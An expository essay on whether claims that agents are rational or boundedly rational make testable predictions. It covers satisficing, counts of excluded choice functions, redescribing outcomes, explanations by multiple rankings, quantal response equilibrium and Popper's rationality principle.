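# Do claims that agents are boundedly rational make testable predictions?

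## What a rationality thesis says and what it means to test one

A rationality thesis is a general claim that some class of agents chooses well, perfectly or within limits, given their own goals and beliefs. An agent can be anything that picks among options, such as a shopper, a firm, a foraging animal or a computer program. Economists base most of their models on such theses, many psychologists doubt them, and some people who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave also start from them. A common complaint is that these theses fit anything an agent might do, so no observation could count against them. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the particular thesis and the assumptions made alongside it.

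### Maximising, satisficing and doing one's best within limits

The strictest thesis is that agents maximise utility. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another. A utility function represents an agent's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for the options she ranks higher, and she maximises utility if she chooses the available option with the highest number. The thesis doesn't restrict what the agent likes. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the example of a person who always chooses whatever causes her the most pain, and she counts as rational in this sense. She also doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as an observer can describe her behaviour as if she were choosing the top item of a ranking.

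Many choices involve risk, and there the thesis becomes a claim about expected utility: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a gamble P that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A gamble's score is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For an agent who values every euro equally, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 scores 5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the gamble scores 0, so the agent prefers the even chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a formula of this kind represents an agent's preferences whenever those preferences meet three conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and the rankings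 never run in a circle. Second, for any three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses their order.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people can or do carry out such computations when a decision is at all complex. He proposed instead that they settle for what is good enough, which economists and psychologists now call satisficing. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, a threshold Simon calls the aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this level, without working out whether a better one might follow. The level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall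 when they are hard to find.

A third thesis is that agents do as well as their limits allow. They still optimise, but their own limits are among the constraints they optimise under. Simon allowed for this too, comparing a limit on computing capacity to an animal's maximum speed, since both restrict what the animal can do. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, defines bounded rationality as "optimizing behavior with additional constraints" and lists several possible constraints: information that takes resources to acquire or process, limited memory, and the effort of thinking itself. Resource-rational models, which assume that an agent makes the best use of limited computing resources, fall under this thesis.

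These theses overlap. In an appendix, Simon worked out what the house seller would do if he knew how likely each future offer was. The best acceptance price for any day equals the price the seller can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day. So a seller who takes the first offer above a set price could be a satisficer, or an optimiser who calculated that price. Simon thought people seldom have the information for the calculation. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality* that once a theorist counts the burden of computing as part of the agent's utility, the problem becomes ordinary maximisation again. The label "boundedly rational" therefore doesn't tell a reader much on its own. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) observe in *Introduction* that it can cover any theory of decision that departs from the standard one.

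All three theses can be read descriptively, as claims about what agents in fact do, or normatively, as standards for judging choices. Only the descriptive reading can be tested against observed behaviour. The Stanford entry compares the normative reading to arithmetic, whose axioms fix what counts as a correct sum, so no survey of schoolchildren's mistakes could refute them. Someone who responds to contrary data by replacing "people maximise expected utility" with "people ought to maximise expected utility" has switched to a different claim. Karl Popper's rationality principle and *The Weak Rationality Principle in Economics* belong to a tradition that treats rationality as a working rule for the social sciences, not as a claim to test.

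### Counting what a thesis rules out

The empirical content of a thesis is the set of possible observations that it rules out. In *Revealed Preference and Model Theory* (2016), Chambers and Echenique describe it as the set of all the theory's falsifiable predictions. They and Eran Shmaya showed in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014) that one can always write this content as a list of prohibitions, each of the form "these observations never occur together". A thesis that prohibits nothing has no empirical content, even if it appears to explain a lot.

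Suppose there are three options, a, b and c. An observer offers the agent every menu with at least two options: the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, and the full menu {a, b, c}. The agent's choice function is the complete list of its picks, one from each menu. There are two possible picks from each pair and three from the full menu, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions.

To rationalise a choice function is to find goals, beliefs or limits under which the thesis predicts the observed choices. For the maximising thesis in this setting, that means finding one ranking such that the agent always picks the highest-ranked option available. Three options have six strict rankings, and each yields a different choice function. So, as Osborne and Rubinstein state, only six of the 24 are rationalisable, and the thesis rules out the other 18. Six of those 18 contain a cycle, in which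 the agent picks a over b, b over c and c over a (or the reverse), combined with any pick from the full menu. In the other twelve, the pairwise choices fit a ranking, but the agent does not pick the top-ranked option from the full menu.

Even this modest restriction depends on assuming that preferences are strict. If the theorist lets the agent be indifferent among all three options, every pick is as good as every other, and all 24 choice functions pass.

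Suppose a satisficer has a fixed aspiration level and always examines options in the same order, taking the last one if none is good enough. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every such agent behaves as if it were maximising a ranking. The ranking puts the satisfactory options first, in the order of search, and then the unsatisfactory ones in reverse order. In their illustration, an employer interviews candidates alphabetically, with a threshold of 0. Candidates a and b have qualities of −1 and −2, c has 1 and d has 3. The ranking that fits the employer's choices is c, d, b, a. It predicts every choice but misdescribes what the employer values, since d has a higher quality than c. The converse also holds. A satisficer who finds every option acceptable, and searches in the order of some ranking, picks exactly what a maximiser of that ranking would pick. With three options, satisficing and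 maximising therefore allow the same six choice functions, and no record of picks from menus can distinguish them.

If the order of search can instead change from menu to menu and all three options are acceptable, any of the 24 choice functions can result, because the agent takes whichever option comes first. Simon recognized this difficulty in chess, where a player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another. He conceded that it is "very hard to predict" which of several mates the player will find, because no theory gives the order of search. The house sale avoids this problem only because the buyers arrive in a definite sequence.

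The thesis that the agent did its best given its limits likewise rules nothing out if those limits may include a failure to notice options. Whatever the agent picks, a defender can reply that it noticed only that option. But if someone states the limit beforehand, for instance that the agent always overlooks c when all three options are on the menu and notices everything in pairs, the thesis again allows six choice functions. Four of them are among the maximiser's six. The other two belong to agents who prefer c to either rival in a pair but take a or b from the full menu. A vaguer limit, that the agent overlooks one option on the full menu but nobody knows which, allows twelve.

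| Assumption about the agent | Choice functions allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises one strict ranking | 6 | 18 |
| Satisfices, with a fixed aspiration level and search order | 6 | 18 |
| Satisfices, with a search order that may change with the menu | 24 | 0 |
| Does its best, but overlooks c on the full menu | 6 | 18 |
| Does its best, but overlooks some one option on the full menu | 12 | 12 |
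| Does its best given limits that nobody has stated | 24 | 0 |

A thesis that assumes less than perfect rationality can still have content. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) examines thirteen published models of choice, most of them exactly defined models of bounded rationality, and shows that the share of choice functions each can explain falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Strict maximisation allows 25% of choice functions when there are three options, but only about 0.12% (24 of 20,736) when there are four. Looser models allow a larger share for the same number of options.

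These counts assume that the observer sees the agent choose from every menu, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. An observer who sees only the picks from {a, b} and {b, c} cannot refute the claim that the agent follows a ranking, since each of the four possible combinations fits some ranking. A thesis's empirical content therefore depends on the data one could collect. In shopping data, budgets take the place of menus. For such data, Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of possible purchases that satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they are consistent with maximising some utility function.

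### Why no thesis meets the evidence alone

Knowing that an agent maximises utility is not enough to predict whether it will choose tea or coffee. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon identifies three inputs to such a prediction: a goal, the assumption of rationality, and a description of the environment. The goal and the environment are auxiliary assumptions, which are premises added to a thesis to derive a prediction from it. If a thesis mentions limits, those are another auxiliary assumption. Even the three-option test, which requires no particular goal, depends on the assumptions that the agent's ranking stays the same between menus, that the agent notices the available options, and that *a* is the same thing wherever it appears.

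If the thesis, together with assumptions about the agent's goals, options and limits, implies that the agent will pick b, and the agent picks a, then at least one of these premises is false. The failed prediction alone doesn't show which one. A defender can keep the thesis and give up an auxiliary assumption instead, which is sometimes sensible because the assumption was wrong.

In *Human Nature in Politics* (1985), Simon went through examples from the political science of the day and concluded that the predictions came mainly from auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the content of the actors' goals. Without extensive research to find the right assumptions, he wrote, the principle of rationality "has little power to make valid predictions" about politics.

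*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) compares expected utility with two rivals: cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses, and disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of expectations weigh more heavily. It tests them on certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people regard as just as good as a given gamble. With their parameters left free, the equations of all three theories exclude little conceivable behaviour. Restricting the parameters to values that earlier research makes plausible excludes most of what the equations leave open, but those values can be wrong. For gambles over gains, with parameters drawn from the earlier research and not fitted to the new data, expected utility kept 85% of the predictive success it has when fitted, prospect theory 66% and disappointment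 aversion 3%. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), each added free parameter improves a model's fit but reduces what the model excludes.

Much of the disagreement about rationality theses is therefore about who may choose the auxiliary assumptions, and when. Osborne and Rubinstein retell an old story about a diner in an unfamiliar city. Offered salmon or steak, he orders salmon. The waiter then returns to say that there are also snails and frog's legs, and the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both choices. But a kitchen that prepares snails is probably a good one, so the steak is likely to be better too, and a ranking fits easily if "good steak" and "poor steak" count as separate items. Whether they do depends on the outcome description, which is the list of features by which two results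 of a choice count as the same or different. If the theorist may change that list after seeing the order, nothing the diner orders could refute the claim that he is rational.

The same applies to claims about an agent's limits. In the example above, "the agent overlooks c on the full menu" was a risky claim because it was made before the agent chose, whereas anyone could have offered it afterwards to explain the choices.

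It may also be impossible to separate goals from limits by observing behaviour. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions. Asked to choose between camera A, with the better rating, and camera B, with more megapixels, 48% chose A and 52% chose B. When the menu also included camera C, which is worse than B on both counts, A's share fell to 30% and B's rose to 68%. If everyone had been choosing the top option in a fixed ranking, adding C could not have raised B's share. Osborne and Rubinstein offer two explanations, both consistent with these percentages. Perhaps C draws people's attention to B, in which case the shift reflects a limit. Or perhaps people like having a reason for their choice, and B being better than C gives them one, in which case the shift reflects their goals.

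## The case that rationality theses rule nothing out

Both explanations of the camera experiment came after the results were known. There are proofs that an observer can always find such an explanation if he is allowed to redescribe the outcomes, let the agent use several rankings, or add random noise to the agent's payoffs. The proofs also make it fairly clear what the observer would have to specify in advance for the thesis to be testable again.

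### Re-describing the outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the slices fits both choices, because a maximiser who picks the medium slice from all three would still pick it once the large slice had gone. Economists call this requirement Chernoff's condition, and Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, count it among the weakest consistency conditions.

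The guest does not seem irrational, though. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) notes that he may care about how greedy he looks. Suppose taking the largest slice on the plate looks greedy and taking any other looks polite. If the description of an outcome includes how greedy the choice looks, taking the medium slice becomes two different outcomes, depending on whether there is a larger slice on the plate.

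| Slices on the plate | Outcomes on offer | The guest takes |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium | Large and greedy; medium and polite | Medium |
| Large, small | Large and greedy; small and polite | Small |
| Medium, small | Medium and greedy; small and polite | Small |
| All three | Large and greedy; medium and polite; small and polite | Medium |

One ranking now fits all four choices: medium and polite, then small and polite, then large and greedy, then medium and greedy.

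This change weakens the maximising thesis, since ten of the 24 possible choice functions fit some ranking of the four new outcomes, compared with six when only size counts. But the thesis still rules out the other 14. For example, it rules out a guest who takes the large slice from the full plate but the medium one when only the large and the medium are there. The large slice looks greedy and the medium one polite in both cases, so nothing relevant to choosing between them has changed.

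An observer who is free to keep adding features can accommodate the other fourteen functions as well. He can make the whole menu part of the outcome, so that "the medium slice from a plate of three" and "the medium slice from a plate of two" are always different outcomes. The four menus then contain nine outcomes, each on only one menu. He can fit any choice function by ranking the four outcomes that the agent picked above the other five. The same method works for any number of options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that a violation of consistency then becomes "a logical impossibility". Defining utility over whole histories of the world has much the same effect, since an agent lives through only one of them.

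Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ordinary theory and this empty one as two ends of a scale. For each option, the theorist states which menus leave it unchanged in the respects the agent cares about. If the menu never makes a difference, this is the ordinary theory, and if it always does, every choice function fits the theory. The greediness description lies in between.

Banning every description that mentions the menu would rule out too much. The diner in the unfamiliar city could still treat good steak and poor steak as separate outcomes, since neither description mentions the menu. But taking the largest slice on the plate cannot be described without mentioning the other slices, so the ban would count ordinary politeness as inconsistent.

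Redescribing outcomes also removes cycles in preferences. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If staying at home and staying at home as a coward are different outcomes, the cycle disappears, and his ranking from best to worst is home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

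The trick works even without a story as plausible as Maurice's. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) gives a general recipe. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the observer splits A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then ranks the first above B, B above C, and C above the second. Filipović applies the recipe to Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates the thought of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Splitting Fiat in the same way makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's.

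Broome's own response was that an observer may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier and ties it to the goodness of the outcomes. As Filipović reads him, if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, then staying at home after refusing them is worse than staying at home after turning down Rome, so Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. But a Fiat share is presumably no worse an investment because Volkswagen shares were also on offer. Herb's two supposed outcomes would then count as one, and his preferences would be circular again.

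With this limit, consistency rules something out, but only because someone has made a value judgement. Moderate Humeans, named after David Hume, think rationality can require an agent's preferences to fit together but can never rule out a single preference on its own. Broome's limit does rule some out, such as Herb's preference for Fiat next to Renault over Fiat next to Volkswagen. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences.

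The limit is an even bigger problem for a theorist who only wants to describe and predict behaviour. Such a theorist needs to know which differences an agent responds to, whereas Broome's limit picks out the ones it would be rational to respond to. If Herb hates Fiat more when Volkswagen is the alternative, he will choose accordingly, and a theory that merges his two outcomes will mispredict his choices. The theorist would also have to settle what makes an outcome better before saying whether any choice was inconsistent. That can be hard even in simple cases. In one variation by Filipović, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a justifier. Even the original story is disputed, since Mamou takes Broome's limit to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home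 are the same outcome.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to do without judgements of this kind. He suggested asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if no cowardice were involved. If he would not, his ranking has a gap and he is inconsistent. This test restricts Maurice's preferences, but no one can give him that choice in practice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. An observer who has only a record of choices therefore cannot use the test, and one who asks Maurice has to trust his answer. Filipović adds that Herb could easily have suitable hypothetical preferences too, in which case he would pass.

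Mamou argues that Broome expects too much of decision theory. In his view, the theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and a separate theory should say which descriptions qualify. Maurice can't claim both that cowardice matters to him and that it doesn't, so an agent like him has to keep to one description and can't change it whenever it suits him. Filipović points out that this doesn't help with Herb, because Herb sincerely cares which shares appear next to which.

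The obvious remedy for a descriptive theorist is to find out beforehand what the agent cares about, using evidence other than the choices under test. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, argues that it is, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take his point to be that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's aims. They also doubt that an observer can ever be certain of having listed all of those aims, since there are infinitely many possible ones. The observer can say only that the choices are incoherent if his description is complete. Even so, an observer who learned from the guest's friends that the guest minds seeming greedy, and who committed to that description, could then look for the fourteen choice functions it excludes.

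### Letting the agent use several rankings

The observer can also leave the slices as they are and suppose that the guest uses one ranking for some plates and another for the rest. Kalai and colleagues worked out the limits of this idea. They say that a set of rankings rationalises a choice function if, for every menu, at least one ranking in the set ranks the agent's pick first among the options on that menu. They suggest treating the menu as information about the options, so that a different menu can call for a different ranking.

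With N options, N rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. The observer writes down one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and explains each choice by the ranking that starts with the option the agent picked. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough.

The proof starts from an option b that the agent does not pick from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, the observer writes down a ranking with that option first, b second, and the rest in any order. If the agent picks some option a other than b from a menu, the ranking that starts with a fits the choice. If the agent picks b, the menu cannot be the full one, so at least one option x is missing. The ranking that starts with x fits this choice, because b is second in that ranking and x is not available. So at least one of the N − 1 rankings fits each choice the agent makes.

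With three options, two rankings are therefore enough for any of the 24 choice functions. The cake-eating guest takes the medium slice from the full plate, so b can be the small slice. From best to worst, the first ranking is then medium, small, large, and the second is large, small, medium. The first fits three of his four choices. The second is needed only when the plate holds just the medium and small slices, because he then takes the small one.

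The thesis allows every choice function because the observer picks the rankings after seeing the choices. If he had to name these two rankings beforehand, but could still decide afterwards which one applied to which plate, the thesis would allow 16 choice functions. It would exclude the eight in which the guest takes the small slice from the full plate, since neither ranking puts the small slice first. If he also had to say beforehand which ranking applied to which plate, the thesis would allow only one choice function.

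Kalai and colleagues also show that most choice functions need that many rankings. As N grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rankings can rationalise falls to zero. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose N − 2 rankings are enough. We can rearrange them so that no two start with the same option, which leaves at least two options, a and b, that come first in none of them. Let T be the set of options that head the rankings in which a is above b. (If T contains more than half of the options other than a and b, we swap the names of a and b.) The agent can then never pick a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because any ranking headed by a member of T puts that member above a, and every other ranking puts b above a. There are at least 2 to the power (N − 2)/2 such menus, and a choice function drawn at random is very unlikely to avoid a on all of them. For 20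 options, their formula implies that less than 0.2% of choice functions need fewer than 19 rankings.

Kalai and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by the smallest number of rankings it needs. The larger this number is, the less the rankings explain. One ranking is ordinary rationality, while N − 1 rankings for N options come close to explaining each choice separately. The claim that an agent uses at most two rankings therefore rules out a lot when there are many options. With 20 options, it excludes more than 99.8% of choice functions. Collecting the evidence would be difficult, however, because a complete record for 20 options would cover more than a million menus, and gaps in the record would make it easier for two rankings to fit.

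The number of rankings is also a rough guide to how orderly behaviour is. Always taking the second-largest of N slices needs only about log₂N rankings, rounded up to a whole number. With 32 slices that makes five, far below the maximum of 31. But suppose a voter places all N possible candidates on a line from left to right and, whenever an odd number are standing, picks the middle one. This rule is simple and predictable, yet it needs more than N − 6√N rankings, which is over 9,400 for 10,000 possible candidates. Kalai and colleagues think such a voter is better explained as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice.

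They admit that their approach is crude and intend it mainly for cases where only the agent's choices are known. If they knew that a guest worried about looking greedy, they would include that worry in the description of the slices, even if a small number of rankings happened to fit.

### Adding noise to the payoffs

Real agents often choose differently from the same menu on different occasions, so many theories predict only how often an agent picks each option. The best-known theory of this kind for games is quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction in game theory, every player's behaviour is a best response to the others' behaviour. People in experiments often depart from this prediction, and quantal response equilibrium modifies it to describe players who usually choose well but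 make errors.

Let p stand for the probabilities with which all the players choose each of their actions. Given p, each action j has an expected payoff uⱼ(p) for the player who is considering it. She does not act on this number alone. She acts on uⱼ(p) + εⱼ, where εⱼ is random noise that averages zero, and takes the action with the highest total. The chance that she takes action j is therefore

Pr[uⱼ(p) + εⱼ ≥ uₖ(p) + εₖ for every action k].

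The probabilities p form a quantal response equilibrium if, for every player and every action, this chance equals the probability that p assigns to the action. So the players make errors but are right about how often everyone else does. The noise could come from a player's mistakes in working out her payoffs, perhaps because processing information takes effort, or from something she cares about that the theorist left out.

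The theory fitted the results of many experiments well, and in 2004 Colin Camerer and two co-authors recommended replacing Nash equilibrium with it as the standard benchmark. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) examined how much evidence this fit provided for the theory. They proved that, in any single game with finitely many players and actions, any frequencies of play in which every action sometimes occurs are a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of the noise. This remains true if the theorist requires the noise to be independent across a player's actions, or instead requires it to be identically distributed, meaning that every action's noise follows the same probability distribution.

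The equilibrium condition looks demanding, since each player's behaviour has to fit everyone else's. But once an observer has recorded how often all the players take each action, the expected payoffs are just numbers, and he can choose the noise for one player at a time. Suppose a player has two actions, and action 1 pays less on average than action 2 by an amount H. The observer has seen her take action 1 with probability q. He needs noise that makes up the gap exactly that often:

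Pr[ε₁ − ε₂ ≥ H] = q.

With independent noise he can proceed like this. The noise on action 1 equals a with probability q, where a is a number between H and 2H, and −aq/(1 − q) the rest of the time, so that it averages zero. The noise on action 2 is +s or −s with equal chances, where s is smaller than a − H. Whenever action 1 gets its bonus a, it comes out ahead, because a − H is larger than s. Whenever it does not, it falls even further behind. The player therefore takes action 1 with probability q. If H is 2 and q is 90%, the observer can set a to 3 and s to 0.5. Action 1 then gains 3 nine times out of ten and loses 27 the tenth time. (The definition strictly requires noise that varies continuously, and Haile and colleagues showed in an earlier version that combinations of bell curves give the same result.)

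The second construction avoids using noise of such different shapes for the two actions, which may look contrived. It gives both actions the same noise distribution but makes the noise on one depend on the noise on the other. The noise on action 2 is a number drawn evenly from the range −κ to κ. The noise on action 1 is that number plus a shift δ, and if the sum goes past κ, it wraps around and continues from −κ. Both noise terms are therefore spread evenly over the same range and average zero.

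Suppose action 1 is worse than action 2 by 2, the shift is 3, and the range is −15 to 15. If the number drawn is between −15 and 12, the noise on action 1 is 3 higher than the noise on action 2. This is more than the gap of 2, so the player takes action 1. If the number is between 12 and 15, adding 3 takes it past the end of the range and it wraps around to the start. The noise on action 1 is then 27 lower, and the player takes action 2. The first interval covers 27 of the 30 units, so she takes the worse action 90% of the time.

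In general, as long as the shift is larger than the gap and smaller than the whole range, she takes action 1 with probability 1 − δ/(2κ). The observer can produce any frequency by changing the range. For example, a range from −150 to 150 gives 99%. If action 1 is better, he applies the construction to action 2 instead.

Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect, and cooperating gives a player a payoff 2 lower than defecting, whatever the other does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both always defect. With the noise just described, both cooperating 90% of the time is a quantal response equilibrium. Noise with other ranges would make 10% or 50% an equilibrium too. Repeating the game a thousand times would measure the frequencies more precisely, but the theory would still fit them. The theorem also covers a single person choosing from one menu.

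Under these assumptions, a theorist who didn't know the payoffs could learn nothing about them from the players' behaviour in one game. More generally, an observer may be able to reconcile any behaviour with any goal.

Haile and colleagues stress that their result "implies no critique of the QRE notion". A theory that can fit any outcome in one game might still be true, but they show that a good fit there is no evidence for it unless the theorist has restricted the noise. Some restrictions are enough to give the theory content. If the noise is independent and identically distributed, for instance, the worse of two actions can never be the more frequent one, so observing it 90% of the time would refute the theory. Most applications did assume noise of this kind. In those, a good fit is some evidence for the theory, and its strength depends on how many outcomes the assumption excludes in the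 game at hand.

Haile and colleagues favour comparing games, on the assumption that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. In the example, the player takes the action that is worse by 2 whenever its noise is 3 higher than the other's. If the experimenter widens the payoff gap to 4 and the noise stays the same, a difference of 3 is no longer enough, and the player should stop taking the worse action. If she still took it 90% of the time, that would contradict the prediction. A defender could reply that the noise had grown with the stakes. Haile and colleagues accept this possibility, so they treat a failed prediction as evidence against the theory only to the extent that one trusts the assumption about noise.

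## Rationality as an assumption kept rather than tested: Popper and his critics

When a prediction fails, Haile and colleagues leave it open whether the theory or the assumption about noise is at fault. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that social scientists should decide in advance always to keep the claim that people act rationally, and to revise their assumptions about those people's circumstances instead. This is surprising advice from Popper, whose best-known argument is that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He gave it in a 1963 lecture to economists at Harvard and in a short essay drawn from the lecture, *The Rationality Principle* (1967).

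### A model and the principle that drives it

Popper begins with eclipses. To predict the date of the next one, an astronomer needs the laws of motion and the present positions of the sun, earth and moon. To explain why lunar eclipses keep happening, and only at full moon, a rough model is enough, with a lamp for the sun, a wooden earth circling it, and a moon circling the earth on a tilted path, so that only some full moons bring an eclipse. The model also needs something to make it move, and Newton's laws do that.

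In Popper's view, social scientists can hardly ever predict particular events, but they can explain typical ones, such as the seasonal rise in unemployment among builders. They do so by situational analysis, which means building a model of a typical situation. The model contains the physical obstacles, institutions and other people that someone has to deal with, along with that person's aims and knowledge. To get from this model to an action, the theorist needs only one more assumption, that people act appropriately to their situation. This is the rationality principle, and it plays the same role as Newton's laws in the model of the eclipse.

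The philosopher Noretta Koertge set out the reasoning in four lines, which Ostapiuk (2024), in *Neoclassical Economics’ Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics*, reproduces. In slightly different words:

1. The agent faced circumstances of kind C.
2. The sensible act in such circumstances is x.
3. People do what is sensible in their circumstances.
4. So the agent did x.

Only the first two lines depend on what is being explained. Theorists of voting and of bank runs would write those lines differently but use the same third line. This is why Popper calls the rationality principle "a kind of zero principle". It adds only that people work out what the model already implies, and he advises theorists to put all of their theory into the model.

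Popper nevertheless thought the principle was false. His counterexample is a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. One exception refutes a universal claim, so nobody can defend the principle as true by definition. But Popper considered it a good approximation and gave several reasons for not blaming it when a theory fails. We already know that people sometimes act inappropriately, so another example teaches us little, whereas correcting a model can teach us something about society. If a theory fails badly, a principle so close to the truth is unlikely to be the main cause. Theorists who gave it up could invent a new kind of foolishness for every case. Finally, tests compare whole theories, and since most of these share the principle, the result can only favour one model over another.

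Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, defends Popper's essay against the charge that it contradicts itself, but he points out that the principle's closeness to the truth is only a statistical argument for keeping it. A principle that holds for most people can still be what fails in a particular case. Even if a theorist describes the driver's street, his car and his wish to park with complete accuracy, the driver may still behave absurdly. Changing the correct description to save the principle would then make the explanation worse. Popper's rule in effect assumes that the error usually lies in the description of the situation, which is reasonable only where people mostly act appropriately.

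### A pedestrian at a red light

Popper's main example is a man named Richard who wants to cross a road. According to *Popperian Situational Analysis*, the model includes the cars, the other pedestrians, the traffic signals, the rules of the road, Richard's aim of getting across and his knowledge of all these things. It leaves out details such as the Verdi tune he is humming. Suppose the theorist assumes that Richard wants to cross safely, sees the light and understands it. The model then predicts that he will wait while the light is red, but he walks.

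Under Popper's rule, the theorist looks for the mistake in the model. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, imagines that Richard is in a hurry and fails to notice the light. Perhaps a parked van hid it. *Popperian Situational Analysis* mentions the less likely possibility that he thinks red means "go". Or he may have seen the light and cared more about saving time. Walking was appropriate in each of these revised models, so the principle survives. The revisions differ in what they imply about Richard's later behaviour.

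| Revised model | What Richard should do later |
|---|---|
| A parked van hid the light | Wait at red once the van has gone |
| He thinks red means "go" | Walk at red and wait at green |
| He was late and saw a gap in the traffic | Wait at red on days when he has time |
| At that moment he wanted to walk more than he wanted to wait | No prediction |

Anyone who comes back the next day can start checking the first three revisions, but the last fits whatever Richard does. Popper drew the same distinction in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. As Ostapiuk recounts, Popper accepted this hypothesis because astronomers could search for the planet. He objected to hypotheses that nobody can test independently of the failure they are meant to explain.

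Holding on to the principle can therefore lead to discoveries. A theorist who insists that Richard's behaviour made sense may inspect the street and find the van, which a theorist who dismisses him as careless has no reason to do. *Popperian Situational Analysis* compares the principle to a searchlight for this reason. But a theorist who only revises the model after each surprise, without going to look, is no better off than the observer who allowed agents unstated limits and could fit all 24 choice functions.

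### Whether the principle is false or empty

The British economist Terence Hutchison had attacked his colleagues' use of the rationality postulate in 1938. He complained that they treated it as both true by definition and informative about the economy. It cannot be both, because a postulate that fits every possible choice cannot predict which one a person will make. O'Brien (2009) explains in *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* that Hutchison made a similar complaint about economic laws that hold only "other things being equal". Unless economists list the other things, they can blame any failed prediction on a change in one of them. Hutchison wanted economists to state clearly what would prove a theory wrong. O'Brien adds that he had read Popper's first major book before any other English economist.

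Popper could answer that his principle cannot be a tautology because it is false. He could also say that his method meets Hutchison's demand by exposing the model to refutation, and that the model is the right thing to test. Some economists instead accept that rationality is a tautology. Sugden (1991) describes a view on which rationality is only consistency, and choices are consistent only relative to a theory that predicts them. On this view, "rational-choice theory" is itself a tautology, and only particular theories of choice can be tested.

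Hutchison also made a point that is harder for Popper to answer. According to a summary by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, quoted in Kizilkaya (2003), he argued that a claim about a tendency is not very informative if other factors often counteract it. Popper gives the example of one flustered driver but doesn't estimate how common such drivers are, so it is hard to tell what would show that the principle is a bad approximation.

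The philosopher Robert Nadeau objected that Popper has two principles. The first, that people act appropriately to the situation as it is, is plainly false. The second is that they act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and Nadeau argued that no observation could refute this. Popper moves from the first to the second in his essay when he discusses Winston Churchill's remark that wars are never won, only lost, which suggests that commanders typically act inadequately. Popper replies that incompetent commanders still act adequately to the situation as they misperceive it, and he explains a madman's actions in the same way. Palacio-Vera and Ayala (2016), in *Popper´s \`Rationality Principle´ reconsidered*, note that Popper later admitted to using both versions. He also added a third, about the situation as the person could and perhaps should have seen it, but never said which version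 social scientists should adopt.

The second version resembles Sigmund Freud's theory, which Popper had criticised elsewhere because it could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it just as easily as a man who gives his life to save one. But *The Rationality Principle* presents Freud's account of neurosis as an example of sound method. In that account, the child adopts the neurosis because it seems the best way out of a situation he cannot cope with.

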